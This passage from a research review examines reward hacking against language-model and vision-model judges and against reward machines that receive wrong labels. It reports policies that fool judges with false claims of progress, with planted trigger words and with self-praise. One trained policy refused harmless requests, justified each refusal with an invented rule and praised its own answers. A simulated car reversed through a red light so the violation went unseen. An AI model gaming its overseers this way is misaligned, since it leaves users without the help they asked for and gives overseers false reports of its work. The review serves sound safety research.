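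False claims of progress had the largest effect. They raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 27.3 points, a relative increase of 93.8%, which implies a rise from about 29% to 56%. The abstract's "up to 90%" is also a relative increase. Changes of tone typically added 5 to 10 points. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the more robust judges, but one set of rewrites still raised its false positive rate from about 6% to 14%. In one record, the agent had to select 30 March but clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the original record but accepted the version in which the agent's reasoning claimed the right date. Difficulty in reading screenshots explains only part of the effect, because GPT-4o's false positive rate still rose by 17.5 points when written captions replaced the images.

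A judge's accuracy on the original records poorly predicted how well it resisted the rewrites. Rewriting added many more false positives for some judges than for others with similar accuracy.

The experiment shows that text alone can mislead a judge. The researchers instructed another model to write the misleading text and trained no policy, so the experiment leaves open whether a policy would learn to write such text during training.

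### Making the judge more suspicious

The simplest defence in *Gaming the Judge* is to warn the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning and tell it to rely on the agent's actions and the screenshots. The table shows how much false claims of progress raised the false positive rate.

| Judge | Standard instructions | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
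| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

Having the judge list the task's key requirements helped some models, but less consistently. A majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of 4 reduced GPT-4o's rise from about 93% to 84%, apparently measured relative to its original rate. Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 more, cutting its rise from roughly 36% to 22%.

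Deleting the agent's reasoning prevents it from influencing the judge, but the judge then rejects more real successes. The share of successes accepted fell by up to 13 points, with the largest drop for o4-mini, probably because a bare action such as a click on a numbered element is hard to interpret. Strong warnings also made judges reject real successes. The researchers conclude that these defences mainly make a judge stricter and do little to help it distinguish real progress from claimed progress. As with visual judges, that strictness makes training more likely to steer a policy towards the remaining false positives.

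### Policies that found the weakness themselves

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language-model policies to answer general requests, using text judges without planted flaws. The judged text was the policies' entire output. A large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller judges on those scores. Direct judges gave a score immediately. The researchers also trained reasoning judges on the reference judge's reasoning, and these wrote out their own reasoning before giving a score.

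Direct and reasoning judges performed similarly on recorded answers. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters had an agreement of 87.8 with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion had 85.9. The researchers then trained policies with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each request from the policy and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

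Most policies ended up with nearly the highest possible score from the judge used to train them. When policies were trained with direct judges of any size, their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. Larger direct judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent it. When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their reference scores kept rising, slowly at first and then sharply after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps.

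When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that a policy that started from Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse harmless requests, justify each refusal with an invented rule and add a favourable assessment of its own answer. It did this consistently in the 100 cases they inspected. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the strategy did not stop it from working.

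The policy also received undeserved high scores from GPT-4.1, which was not used in its training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. This is a practical weakness in the panel test proposed by Wan and colleagues, because a panel of judges like GPT-4.1 could have confirmed much of an improvement that was not real. The exploit does not always transfer as well, since policies that started from two other models scored lower on the benchmark.

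The scores from gpt-oss-120b are not ground truth, although Liu and colleagues call it a "gold-standard" judge. The evidence of exploitation comes from reading the answers, which plainly do not do what the user asked. The researchers also trained reasoning judges that had not imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Policies exploited these judges too, but their answers no longer got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. This may be because a judge that learns from another judge's reasoning picks up some of its blind spots, though that would not account for GPT-4.1.

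*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder case, discovered by accident. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the correct answer to each question and only had to say whether the policy's answer matched it. During one run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). They contained a generic opening and no solution, and the judge consistently accepted them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, reports that 94.26% of the outputs took this form.

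Zhao and colleagues then gave several judges ten near-empty responses to the same questions. On a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 51% of them on average, GPT-4o 10%, and Claude 4 less than 1%. These are older models, and the weakness depends heavily on the judge. Fine-tuning a judge on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers brought the rate close to zero, even for openings missing from the fine-tuning data. However, the researchers tested the fine-tuned judges on fixed responses and did not train a policy against them.

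*AdvJudge-Zero*, another study in the survey, did train policies against a repaired judge. With the original judge, five of ten runs on a set of maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge on known triggers, none of the eight collapses they had seen across two datasets recurred, but a new search still found other triggers that worked. Whether a run collapses can also depend heavily on chance. Half the maths runs with the original judge never collapsed, although the judge had the same weakness in all of them.

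### Flaws planted on purpose

Planting a known flaw in a checker lets researchers measure exactly when a policy starts to exploit it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A simple program rather than a language model checked each answer, and the researchers altered the program to accept any output that contained a chosen word. They could still compare every answer with the correct one.

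The effect on accuracy depended on the trigger word. A policy built on Qwen3-1.7B had 20.6% accuracy before training and reached 85.6% when trained with the correct checker. When the checker also accepted any output containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. With "Certainly" as the trigger, it ended at 64.3%.

When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic. With "Certainly", it put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning. But once nearly every output contained the trigger, nearly every output received the full reward. The algorithm reinforces answers that score above others to the same question, so it then had almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving.

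To predict which triggers would do this kind of harm, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs $y$ that contain the trigger. $A^*(y)$ is the output's true reward minus the average for its question, divided by the standard deviation. A positive $C(t)$ means that outputs with the trigger are correct more often than average. The researchers planted about 60 three-word phrases, one per training run. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

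| Planted phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but one was about twice as common before training. The policy dropped the rarer phrase and learned the task normally, but it adopted the more common one by repeating its instructions over and over without answering.

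The average error rate did not predict the outcome. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers that were too high or too low by less than a set margin. When the researchers made it accept errors in one direction only, the initial false positive rate fell, but the resulting policies were worse, particularly for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that one-directional errors push the policy steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

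Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a language-model judge. One copy of the judge scored the answer against a rubric. A second copy checked for a chosen feature, which raised the reward by 0.5 if present. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a special format. The researchers tested each feature on the datasets VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions).

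The policy exploited the flaw in six of the eight settings. The table gives the step by which both the excess reward and the use of the feature had clearly risen. It also gives an odds ratio for the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
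| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |

Within each dataset, policies were quicker to exploit features that already accompanied good answers, though six runs are too few to establish a rule. The policies never exploited blessings on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for them to find in the time available.

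Of the planted flaws, rewarding self-praise is the most similar to letting an agent misreport its own work. Policies took longest to exploit it on both datasets, but it hurt task performance the most. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unaltered judge and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. A 400-step training run would have missed the problem, and the strategy that fooled gpt-oss-120b took even longer to appear, so a short run without exploitation is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

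### When a false positive is worth pursuing

These experiments suggest that two conditions must hold for a policy to learn to exploit the judge. The policy must sometimes produce the trigger during training, because training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs, and the trigger must receive more reward than honest attempts at the task.

Egashira and colleagues provide a clear test of the first condition. They repeated the "python" experiment with a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote the word during training. Although the checker had the same flaw that had ruined the other model, this model's accuracy rose much as it did with the correct checker.

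For the second condition, suppose that honest attempts succeed with probability $a$, and that the checker accepts every correct answer. Let $c$ be the share of outputs with the trigger that are correct, and let $b$ be the probability that the trigger gets a wrong one accepted. Using the trigger then pays more on average if

$$c + (1-c)\,b > a.$$

This is similar to the earlier comparison between a trick and honest work. It leaves out the time each takes, but allows for a correct output that also contains the trigger.

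The policy could use the trigger "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, so $c$ was close to $a$ and using the trigger increased the reward for any $b$ above zero. Once every output contains the trigger, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets $b$ on average, so getting the sum right adds $1-b$. At $b=1$, it adds nothing and learning stops. At lower values it still adds some reward, which fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that policies improved when the checker accepted the trigger less often.

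With "python", the answers were almost always wrong, so $c$ was close to zero and the condition reduces to $b > a$. When the trigger worked every time, using it always earned at least as much reward as solving the problem honestly. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and accuracy rose almost as it did with the correct checker.

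Gupta and Joshi attribute that last result to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends only on the true answers, so it does not change with how often the trigger works. The inequality suggests a different explanation. At the start, honest attempts succeeded about 20% of the time, so a trigger that worked half the time was rewarded more often. However, the untrained model already succeeded 53% of the time when it chose its words less randomly, so a little training may have made honest attempts the better option before the trigger became common.

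Not every real flaw meets these conditions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives caused by gaps in a published set of tests for short programs. The gaps were already there when the tests were released. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps added 8.37 points to the training reward but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20 points. False positives occurred throughout training, but their share did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy did not learn to seek them out.

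Using a perfect checker some of the time can make the trigger less rewarding. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one once every ten steps, this largely repaired the runs in which accuracy had stopped improving. To prevent a collapse, they had to use the correct checker every other step. Even then, the policy usually learned to solve the sum but kept producing the trigger, so its outputs would still have exploited the faulty checker.

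### Rubrics learned from real outcomes

Another approach is to write better instructions for the judge. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, aimed to stop judges from accepting fluent accounts of failed work. Using records of agent runs with known outcomes, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the rubric based on the judge's mistakes. They kept the version that made the judge's verdicts agree best with the known outcomes, then used it unchanged on new tasks, where the judge could read the record but not check the environment.

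On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark with 173 labelled records, the rate of false passes was 0.173 with a general rubric and 0.115 with the learned one. This is a reduction of about a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half. The whole difference came from three records that only the learned rubric correctly rejected. It made no new mistakes, but a result this small could easily be chance. The gain in overall agreement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.248$).

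On WebShop, a simulated shop that gives partial credit, the learned rubric ranked outcomes slightly better than the general rubric, with a rank correlation of 0.410 against 0.370, but the general rubric's scores were closer to the true ones.

Quinn and colleagues' search chose rubrics by overall agreement, which counts a false pass and a missed success equally. Demo2Reward, which searches for better instructions to a visual judge, gave false passes far more weight, and a search for rubrics to use in training could do the same. Quinn and colleagues used their rubric only for evaluation, so it has not been tested against a policy that could learn to exploit it during training.

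### A sequence of judged events

All the experiments above concern verdicts on a finished answer or record, and none includes an automaton. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, write that studies of training with "agentic verification" do not yet exist. They appear to mean studies of how a judge's errors affect the training of agents, because researchers have already trained agents on such verdicts. *Gaming the Judge* cites one example, WebRL, a web agent that learns from a language model's feedback. The survey therefore does not measure what happens when a policy trains on a language model's judgments of an automaton's events.

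Training on rubrics comes closest to judging parts of a task, because the judge gives several verdicts on each answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge scored medical answers item by item. As training went on, the share of newly credited items that did not deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend. The rise is consistent with exploitation, but the policy may also have satisfied the easier items first, so that more of the judge's later decisions were about items that answers rarely satisfied.

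If the two conditions carry over to reward machines, the agent's own account could make several false events easy to reach. Suppose a booking agent has to select a date, choose a room and confirm the reservation, and a judge reads its record after each step. The agent could produce the false events in the order the machine requires by claiming success at every step, whereas a robot might need a different deceptive position for each proposition. A designer could withhold the agent's reasoning from the judge whenever the website's response, such as a confirmation page, is enough to settle a proposition. Where the response is hard to interpret without the reasoning, the judge would probably miss some real successes, as o4-mini did.

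## Mathematical analysis of wrong labels in an automaton

A reward machine uses each label twice. The label helps decide the reward, and it also updates the machine state, which serves as the policy's memory of how far the task has come. If $\hat L_t$ is the set of propositions that the judge returns at step $t$, and $\hat u_t$ is the machine state at that moment, then

$$r_t = \delta_r(\hat u_t, \hat L_t), \qquad \hat u_{t+1} = \delta_u(\hat u_t, \hat L_t).$$

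In the first formula, a wrong label changes which behaviour training reinforces, and in the second it changes what the policy does next. For example, after a false *inside* label, the robot goes on to shut the drawer.

The reward and the memory need not depend on the same labels. In the 2024 experiments of Li and colleagues, the reward came from the true labels and only the memory came from uncertain ones. One task required a simulated robot car to touch the pillar of a named colour, touch no other, and then enter a portal. The label models were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counted as touched. All the trained policies still did well, and Li and colleagues think this is because the car could remove the doubt by driving closer. If the judge's labels had also determined the reward, the car would have gained nothing by driving closer once the judge had labelled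 the pillar as touched.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses uncertain labels in both places. Its method, Prob-IRM, keeps a belief $\tilde u_t$ over machine states and pays the expected reward under that belief. With a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state $u_A$ (task done) and −1 for the rejecting state $u_R$ (unrecoverable failure), each step pays

$$\big(\tilde u_{t+1}(u_A) - \tilde u_t(u_A)\big) - \big(\tilde u_{t+1}(u_R) - \tilde u_t(u_R)\big).$$

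If an episode starts with no belief in either state, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is $\tilde u_T(u_A) - \tilde u_T(u_R)$. Training therefore rewards a high final belief that the task is done, whether or not it is. Prob-IRM receives the true outcome when an episode ends and uses it to decide when to revise the machine, but does not change the reward.

### Errors that stay in the machine

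If a machine has no transition back, later evidence cannot undo a false event. Li and colleagues prove this with a small example. A hidden condition is true or false with equal probability and does not change during the episode. The machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ if the condition is true, and no transition leads out of $u_1$. The agent's first observation is uninformative, so the correct belief in $u_1$ is 0.5. The second observation reveals that the condition is false, so the correct belief drops to 0. But if the agent updates its belief one label at a time, probability can only move forward along the machine's transitions, so at least 0.5 stays in $u_1$ however accurate the later labels are.

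A backward transition makes the machine much less likely to be in the wrong state. Suppose the judge wrongly returns *inside* in 2% of frames, independently, and the machine steps back whenever the judge returns "not *inside*". The machine state then depends only on the latest label, so it is wrong 2% of the time. Without the backward transition, it is wrong after 100 frames with probability 0.87. Even with the backward transition, the machine can wrongly advance if the next event arrives during a frame in which the state is wrong.

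When a proposition describes something to avoid, false positives hurt the policy and false negatives help it. A false positive on a goal gives the policy a reward it hasn't earned, but a false positive on a safety proposition, such as "the robot has broken a glass", penalizes a policy that did nothing wrong. With false negatives, a policy can learn to commit violations where the judge misses them, as in Li and colleagues' Traffic Light task, where a car cannot see the light while reversing.

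The chance of missing a violation also depends on how long it stays visible. A broken glass stays broken, so a judge that misses it in 10% of images, with independent errors, would miss it in five images in a row only once in 100,000 cases. Running a red light lasts only a moment, and if the judge misses it then, the automaton never records it.

If each step carries a 2% risk of a false alarm that ends the episode with no reward, a safe episode of 40 steps finishes without a false alarm with probability $0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$. For a safe policy, these false alarms reduce the expected reward as much as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to $0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.97$ would. The policy therefore has a stronger incentive to hurry, which a safety rule should not encourage.

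### How far random errors carry a machine

Consider a robot that never achieves anything, watched by a judge that wrongly accepts the proposition the machine is waiting for in 2% of steps, independently. A task with one proposition ends in a false success within 100 steps with probability $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. If the machine requires $k$ propositions in order and can make one transition per step, it needs $k$ false positives in $n$ steps. With a false positive rate of $f$, the probability is

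$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} f^j (1-f)^{n-j}.$$

| Propositions in order | False success within 100 steps | Within 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

An ordered task thus protects against random errors, but this protection weakens in long episodes. Ordering also increases the benefit of a more accurate judge. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.1% lowers the probability of false completion within 100 steps from 0.87 to 0.10 for one proposition, and from 0.32 to about 0.00015 for three.

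Accumulating errors of this kind affected Prob-IRM's experiments. In one task, an agent on a grid had to visit a coffee machine and then an office. When the sensors for both places were noisy, each step moved a little belief towards the accepting state, and the program ended an episode once the terminal states held half the belief. Under these conditions, a correct, handcrafted machine did worse than the one Prob-IRM learned, because belief built up more slowly in the learned machine. With the noisiest sensors, agents did well at visiting up to three places in order, less well with four and very badly with five. *Robust Reward Machine Learning* attributes the decline to a shortage of successful episodes with no labelling errors, which the method needs to learn the machine, so this result is about learning an automaton and does not measure exploitation.

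Random errors also weaken the incentive to work. Suppose that an honest attempt at a subgoal takes 40 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, that the judge accepts every real success, and that the first acceptance gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no false positives, the expected return is $0.9 \times 0.99^{40} \approx 0.602$ for the attempt and zero for doing nothing. With the 2% false positive rate, the expected return is 0.63 for a robot that does nothing for 100 steps and about 0.73 for one that works, since false positives can also occur during work. Working is still better, but its advantage falls from 0.60 to 0.10.

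### A policy that can find the error

These calculations treat each verdict as a fresh roll of a die, but a VLM's errors depend on the image. Let $e(s)$ be the probability that the judge wrongly accepts the proposition in state $s$, and $d_\pi(s)$ the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there, counting only states in which the proposition is false. The false positive rate is the average

$$\mathrm{FPR}_\pi = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, e(s).$$

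The judge is fixed, so training changes $d_\pi$ but not $e$. If the judge always errs in 2% of the states and never in the others, a policy that visits all states equally has a false positive rate of 2%, while one that goes straight to a misjudged state and stays there has a rate of 100%.

For the ordered task, the robot then no longer depends on chance to get the three false positives. If it can reach one misjudged state for each proposition, and each takes five steps, it completes the machine in 15 steps with certainty. Before, it had a probability of 0.32 of completing the machine in 100 steps. The remaining protection comes from the best-judged proposition. If the robot cannot reach any state where the judge wrongly returns *closed*, the drawer machine cannot finish until the drawer is really closed, although the robot can still collect the rewards for the earlier transitions.

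### When a trick is worth more than the work

The honest subgoal in the earlier comparison is worth 0.602. A five-step trick that fools the judge with probability $b$ is worth $0.99^5\, b \approx 0.951\,b$, so it is worth more than the honest subgoal when $b$ exceeds $0.602/0.951$, or about 63%.

In a reward machine, the comparison must include what comes afterwards. Let $r$ be the reward for the current transition, $W_h$ the value of the rest of the task after doing the step honestly, and $W_f$ its value after faking it. If a failed attempt of either kind earns nothing more, the trick pays when

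$$b > 0.633 \times \frac{r + W_h}{r + W_f}.$$

Suppose there is one further step, which also pays 1, takes 40 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. The threshold then depends on how the two steps are physically connected:

| After faking the first step, the second step | Value of the second step | The trick pays if it works more than |
|---|---|---|
| can be done as usual | 0.602 | 63% of the time |
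| requires doing the first step properly, without pay | 0.362 | 74% of the time |
| has become impossible | 0 | never |
| can be faked just as easily | 0.951$b$ | 63% of the time |

The drawer task contains both kinds of connection. A robot that fakes *open* still faces a shut drawer, so it has to either go back and open it or fake *inside* too. A robot that fakes *inside* can close the drawer as usual. Adding a last step that needs the cube would hinder this robot, but the bottom row of the table shows that the physical connection gives no protection if the robot can fake every step.

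The 63% threshold assumes that the robot must choose between the trick and the work. But if the trick fails and has cost only five steps, the robot can still do the work. Trying the trick first is then worthwhile when

$$0.951\,\big(b + (1-b)\times 0.602\big) > 0.602,$$

which holds for any $b$ above about 8%. With a second step that requires the first to be done properly, the threshold is about 12%, and if faking the first step makes the second impossible, the trick still never pays. The robot needs to find out whether the trick worked, and a reward machine supplies exactly this information, because the machine state is one of the policy's inputs. The threshold could be much higher for a trick that uses up something the honest attempt needs, such as a cube that falls off the table.

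A designer can also change how the machine rewards intermediate steps. Prob-IRM uses potential-based shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(u)$ to each machine state and adds a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)$ at every step. The discounted sum of these bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0)$. If the designer sets the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, for whatever reason, this sum is $-\Phi(u_0)$ for every episode. A robot that fakes *inside* and stops there gets a bonus and then loses it. Setting the potential to zero does not stop a robot that goes on to close the empty drawer, because the final reward does not cancel. Prob-IRM itself gives the accepting state the highest potential, so its bonuses do not cancel in this way.

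### A problem with a hidden machine state

Errors in the policy's memory have a theory of their own, which Li and colleagues developed in 2024. They begin with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent receives observations that may not reveal the full state. Their first theorem states that a reward machine with uncertain labels is equivalent to a POMDP whose state is the pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and true machine state. The environment moves as before, and the machine follows the true labelling function $L$:

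$$P'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u), a\big) = P(s' \mid s,a)\;\mathbf{1}\big[\delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) = u'\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The observations depend only on $s$, so the agent has to infer $u$ from its history of observations and actions.

The second theorem is that the choice of label model does not affect the best possible behaviour. A label model takes the agent's history as input, so its output adds no information, and an ideal policy could work from the history alone. A good label model only makes such a policy easier to learn. The third theorem is that access to the true labels can improve the best possible behaviour if part of the state is hidden, but not if the agent can observe the whole state. For example, suppose one of two buttons gives a reward, the rewarded button stays the same throughout the episode,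 and the observations give no hint which one it is. Without labels the agent can only guess, but after a single true label it could choose the right button for the rest of the episode.

All three theorems assume that the reward follows the true labels, so they cover a judge that gives a policy wrong information but not one whose labels determine the reward in training. In the latter case, $\hat L$ replaces $L$ in both the machine's transitions and its rewards, and the best policy is the one that earns the most reward under the judge's labels. The second theorem then no longer holds, because replacing the judge changes the task.

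### Three ways to track the machine state

Few learning algorithms can work out the machine state from raw history, so Li and colleagues compare three methods that estimate it for the policy.

*Naive* tracking treats the most likely labels at each step as true and runs the machine on them, $\hat u_t = \delta_u(\hat u_{t-1}, \hat L_t)$. Any design that feeds yes-or-no verdicts straight into the machine implicitly uses this method.

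*Independent Belief Updating* uses the probability $M_t(\sigma)$ that the label model assigns to each set of propositions $\sigma$. It spreads the previous belief across the machine's transitions in proportion:

$$\tilde u_t(u) = \sum_{\sigma,\,u'} \mathbf{1}\big[\delta_u(u',\sigma) = u\big]\; \tilde u_{t-1}(u')\; M_t(\sigma).$$

*Temporal Dependency Modelling* predicts the belief over machine states from the whole history, without going through the individual propositions. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, can learn to make this prediction from histories for which the true machine state is known.

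Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, given some ideal model, it would produce the exact probability of each machine state for every possible history.

| Method | Fully observed environment | Partially observed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | consistent | not always |
| Independent Belief Updating | consistent | not always |
| Temporal Dependency Modelling | consistent | consistent |

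In a fully observed environment, an ideal model gets every label right, so all three methods follow the machine exactly. With a hidden state, Naive tracking fails because it always settles on one machine state and so cannot represent a probability of 0.5. Independent Belief Updating fails in the hidden-condition example, where half the belief stays stuck in $u_1$. Temporal Dependency Modelling is consistent almost by definition, because its ideal model is one that outputs the right answer. Consistency is therefore a minimum requirement that rules out methods that would fail even with a perfect model, but it doesn't indicate how a method will perform with a real VLM.

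### Digging twice in the same place

The mining robot from the beginning shows how the methods differ in practice. Four cells on the right of its grid contain gold, and two cells nearer the start contain worthless pyrite. The robot receives a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to the depot, and a small penalty for each move. Its only information about what the cells contain is a fixed probability of gold for each one.

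Consider a cell with a probability of 0.3. After one dig, Independent Belief Updating gives a belief of 0.3 that the robot has gold. After a second dig in the same cell it gives $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, and after $k$ digs

$$1 - 0.7^k,$$

which is 0.83 for five digs and 0.97 for ten. The correct probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. The formula would be right for $k$ different cells with unrelated contents. Li and colleagues' version of Temporal Dependency Modelling for this task updates the belief only on the first dig in each cell.

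The trained agents behaved accordingly. With Naive tracking, the robot typically dug in the nearby pyrite cell whose probability of gold was 0.6 and went straight to the depot. With Independent Belief Updating, it dug repeatedly in the same places. With Temporal Dependency Modelling, it dug in several different cells before leaving, which raises the actual chance of having gold.

The earlier *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) varied the size of the errors, starting from zero, in a similar mine. In one version the probabilities were somewhat wrong everywhere, and in the other a single worthless cell looked promising. Naive tracking tolerated small errors but failed as soon as any cell's probability crossed the 0.5 threshold. Independent Belief Updating performed poorly overall, usually because the robot kept digging in one cell. A version that treated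 repeated digs as a single piece of evidence was much more robust. With no errors, all the methods were close to optimal, so the errors caused the failures.

These robots learned to produce false positives even though they received the true reward and a load of pyrite earned nothing at the depot. This probably happened because of Q-learning, the algorithm used in both studies, which estimates the value of an action from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the situation that follows. If the estimate for "has gold" is based partly on episodes with real gold, any action that leads to a false "has gold" also gets a high estimate, and the pyrite was closer. True rewards remove the direct reward for a false positive, but a policy with a faulty memory can still learn to cause one.

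If the belief also determined the reward, as it does in Prob-IRM, the policy would have a direct incentive to dig repeatedly in the same cell. Digging there ten times and then going to the depot would earn a reward of up to 0.97, even though the load has a 30% chance of being gold.

### Why calibration fails when the policy adapts

A designer might try to correct a judge's errors with Bayes' rule, using error rates measured on recordings. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), the conference paper that introduced Prob-IRM, did this with simulated sensors. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each positive verdict multiplies the odds by the judge's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate.

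If a proposition has a prior probability of 0.1, its prior odds are 1 to 9. For a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a positive verdict multiplies these odds by $0.9/0.05 = 18$, which gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. A second positive verdict raises the odds to 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97, but only if it is independent evidence. If the robot has stayed still and the judge has received the same image twice, the correct probability is still 0.67.

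*Robust Reward Machine Learning* works through a similar case for the agent at the coffee machine. When a sensor that is right 99% of the time detects coffee, the belief that the agent has reached the coffee machine rises to 0.65. If the agent stays in the same cell, two more identical readings raise the belief to 0.88 and then 0.96. The paper reports that this buildup had minimal practical impact in its experiments, but that may not hold for a VLM. Most of the experiments used simulated sensors with set error rates, and if each reading's error was drawn separately, repeated readings did add evidence. One test replaced these sensors with trained classifiers, which would tend to repeat the same mistake in the same place. Both Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine then settled at lower performance, but repeated errors may not be the cause, because the classifiers were also quite inaccurate for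 some propositions.

Accounting for repeated images would solve only part of the problem, because exploitation also changes the false positive rate. The table applies Bayes' rule to a single positive verdict from the same judge, with the prior still at 0.1, as a policy learns to find its errors:

| False positive rate on the policy's current behaviour | Correct probability after one positive verdict |
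|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

A filter that still uses the original 5% gives 0.67 in every row. In the last row, the judge accepts true and false cases equally often, so a positive verdict leaves the probability at its prior value. The prior may also fall, since a policy that has found a trick attempts the real task less often. If the policy holds its deceptive position for a second frame, the old filter gives 0.97, while the correct probability is 0.10 or less. A high confidence threshold therefore offers little protection, because the policy can cross it by holding the position for more frames.

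Temporal Dependency Modelling could in principle learn that repeated verdicts add no information and that the current policy produces many false ones, but only by training on histories like those the policy now produces. Li and colleagues trained their predictors on 2,000 episodes from a random policy, and in two of their environments continued training them on the policy's own data. Their 2022 paper proves that the belief predictor and policy are jointly optimal under two strong conditions, that every possible history keeps occurring during training and that both networks reach their best possible settings. Training the predictor also requires the true machine state for those histories. A simulator can provide it, but on a real robot someone would have to keep labelling new episodes for as long as the policy keeps changing, and designers usually choose a VLM as the judge to avoid that work.

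## Experiments with reward machines that receive wrong labels

Researchers have trained policies with reward machines whose labels were sometimes wrong, and the policies' behaviour depended on what the labels affected. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a wrong label affected only the policy's memory of its progress. In RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon's system that uses a VLM as the labelling function, a wrong label also changes the reward, so a policy could gain more reward by causing one.

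### A car that reverses past the traffic light

In the 2024 study's Traffic Light task, a car on a small grid must drive along a road, pick up a package and take it home. A traffic light on the road cycles through green, yellow and red, and the green and red phases last a random number of steps. The car can drive forwards or backwards, wait, or make a U-turn, but its only camera faces forwards. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 for picking up the package and 1 for returning home. It also subtracts a penalty if the car crossed on red, but only once the car gets home.

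When the car enters the junction in reverse, the camera points away from the light. Naive tracking runs the reward machine on the most likely labels. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so when the camera can't see it, the machine records that the car has not crossed on red. The trained car often reversed through the junction, even on red, because this was quicker than waiting for green. The error is a false negative on an event the car should avoid, and reversing made it more frequent.

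More training data for the labelling function would not have helped, because Li and colleagues kept training theirs on the policy's own driving and so had practically unlimited data. "Probably not red" is the correct estimate for a light the camera can't see, but recording it as certain is a mistake. Independent Belief Updating keeps the probability. If the light were red 40% of the time, the belief in a violation would be 0.4 after the car crossed without seeing the light and zero after it crossed on a visible green. With this method, the car learned to face the light and wait.

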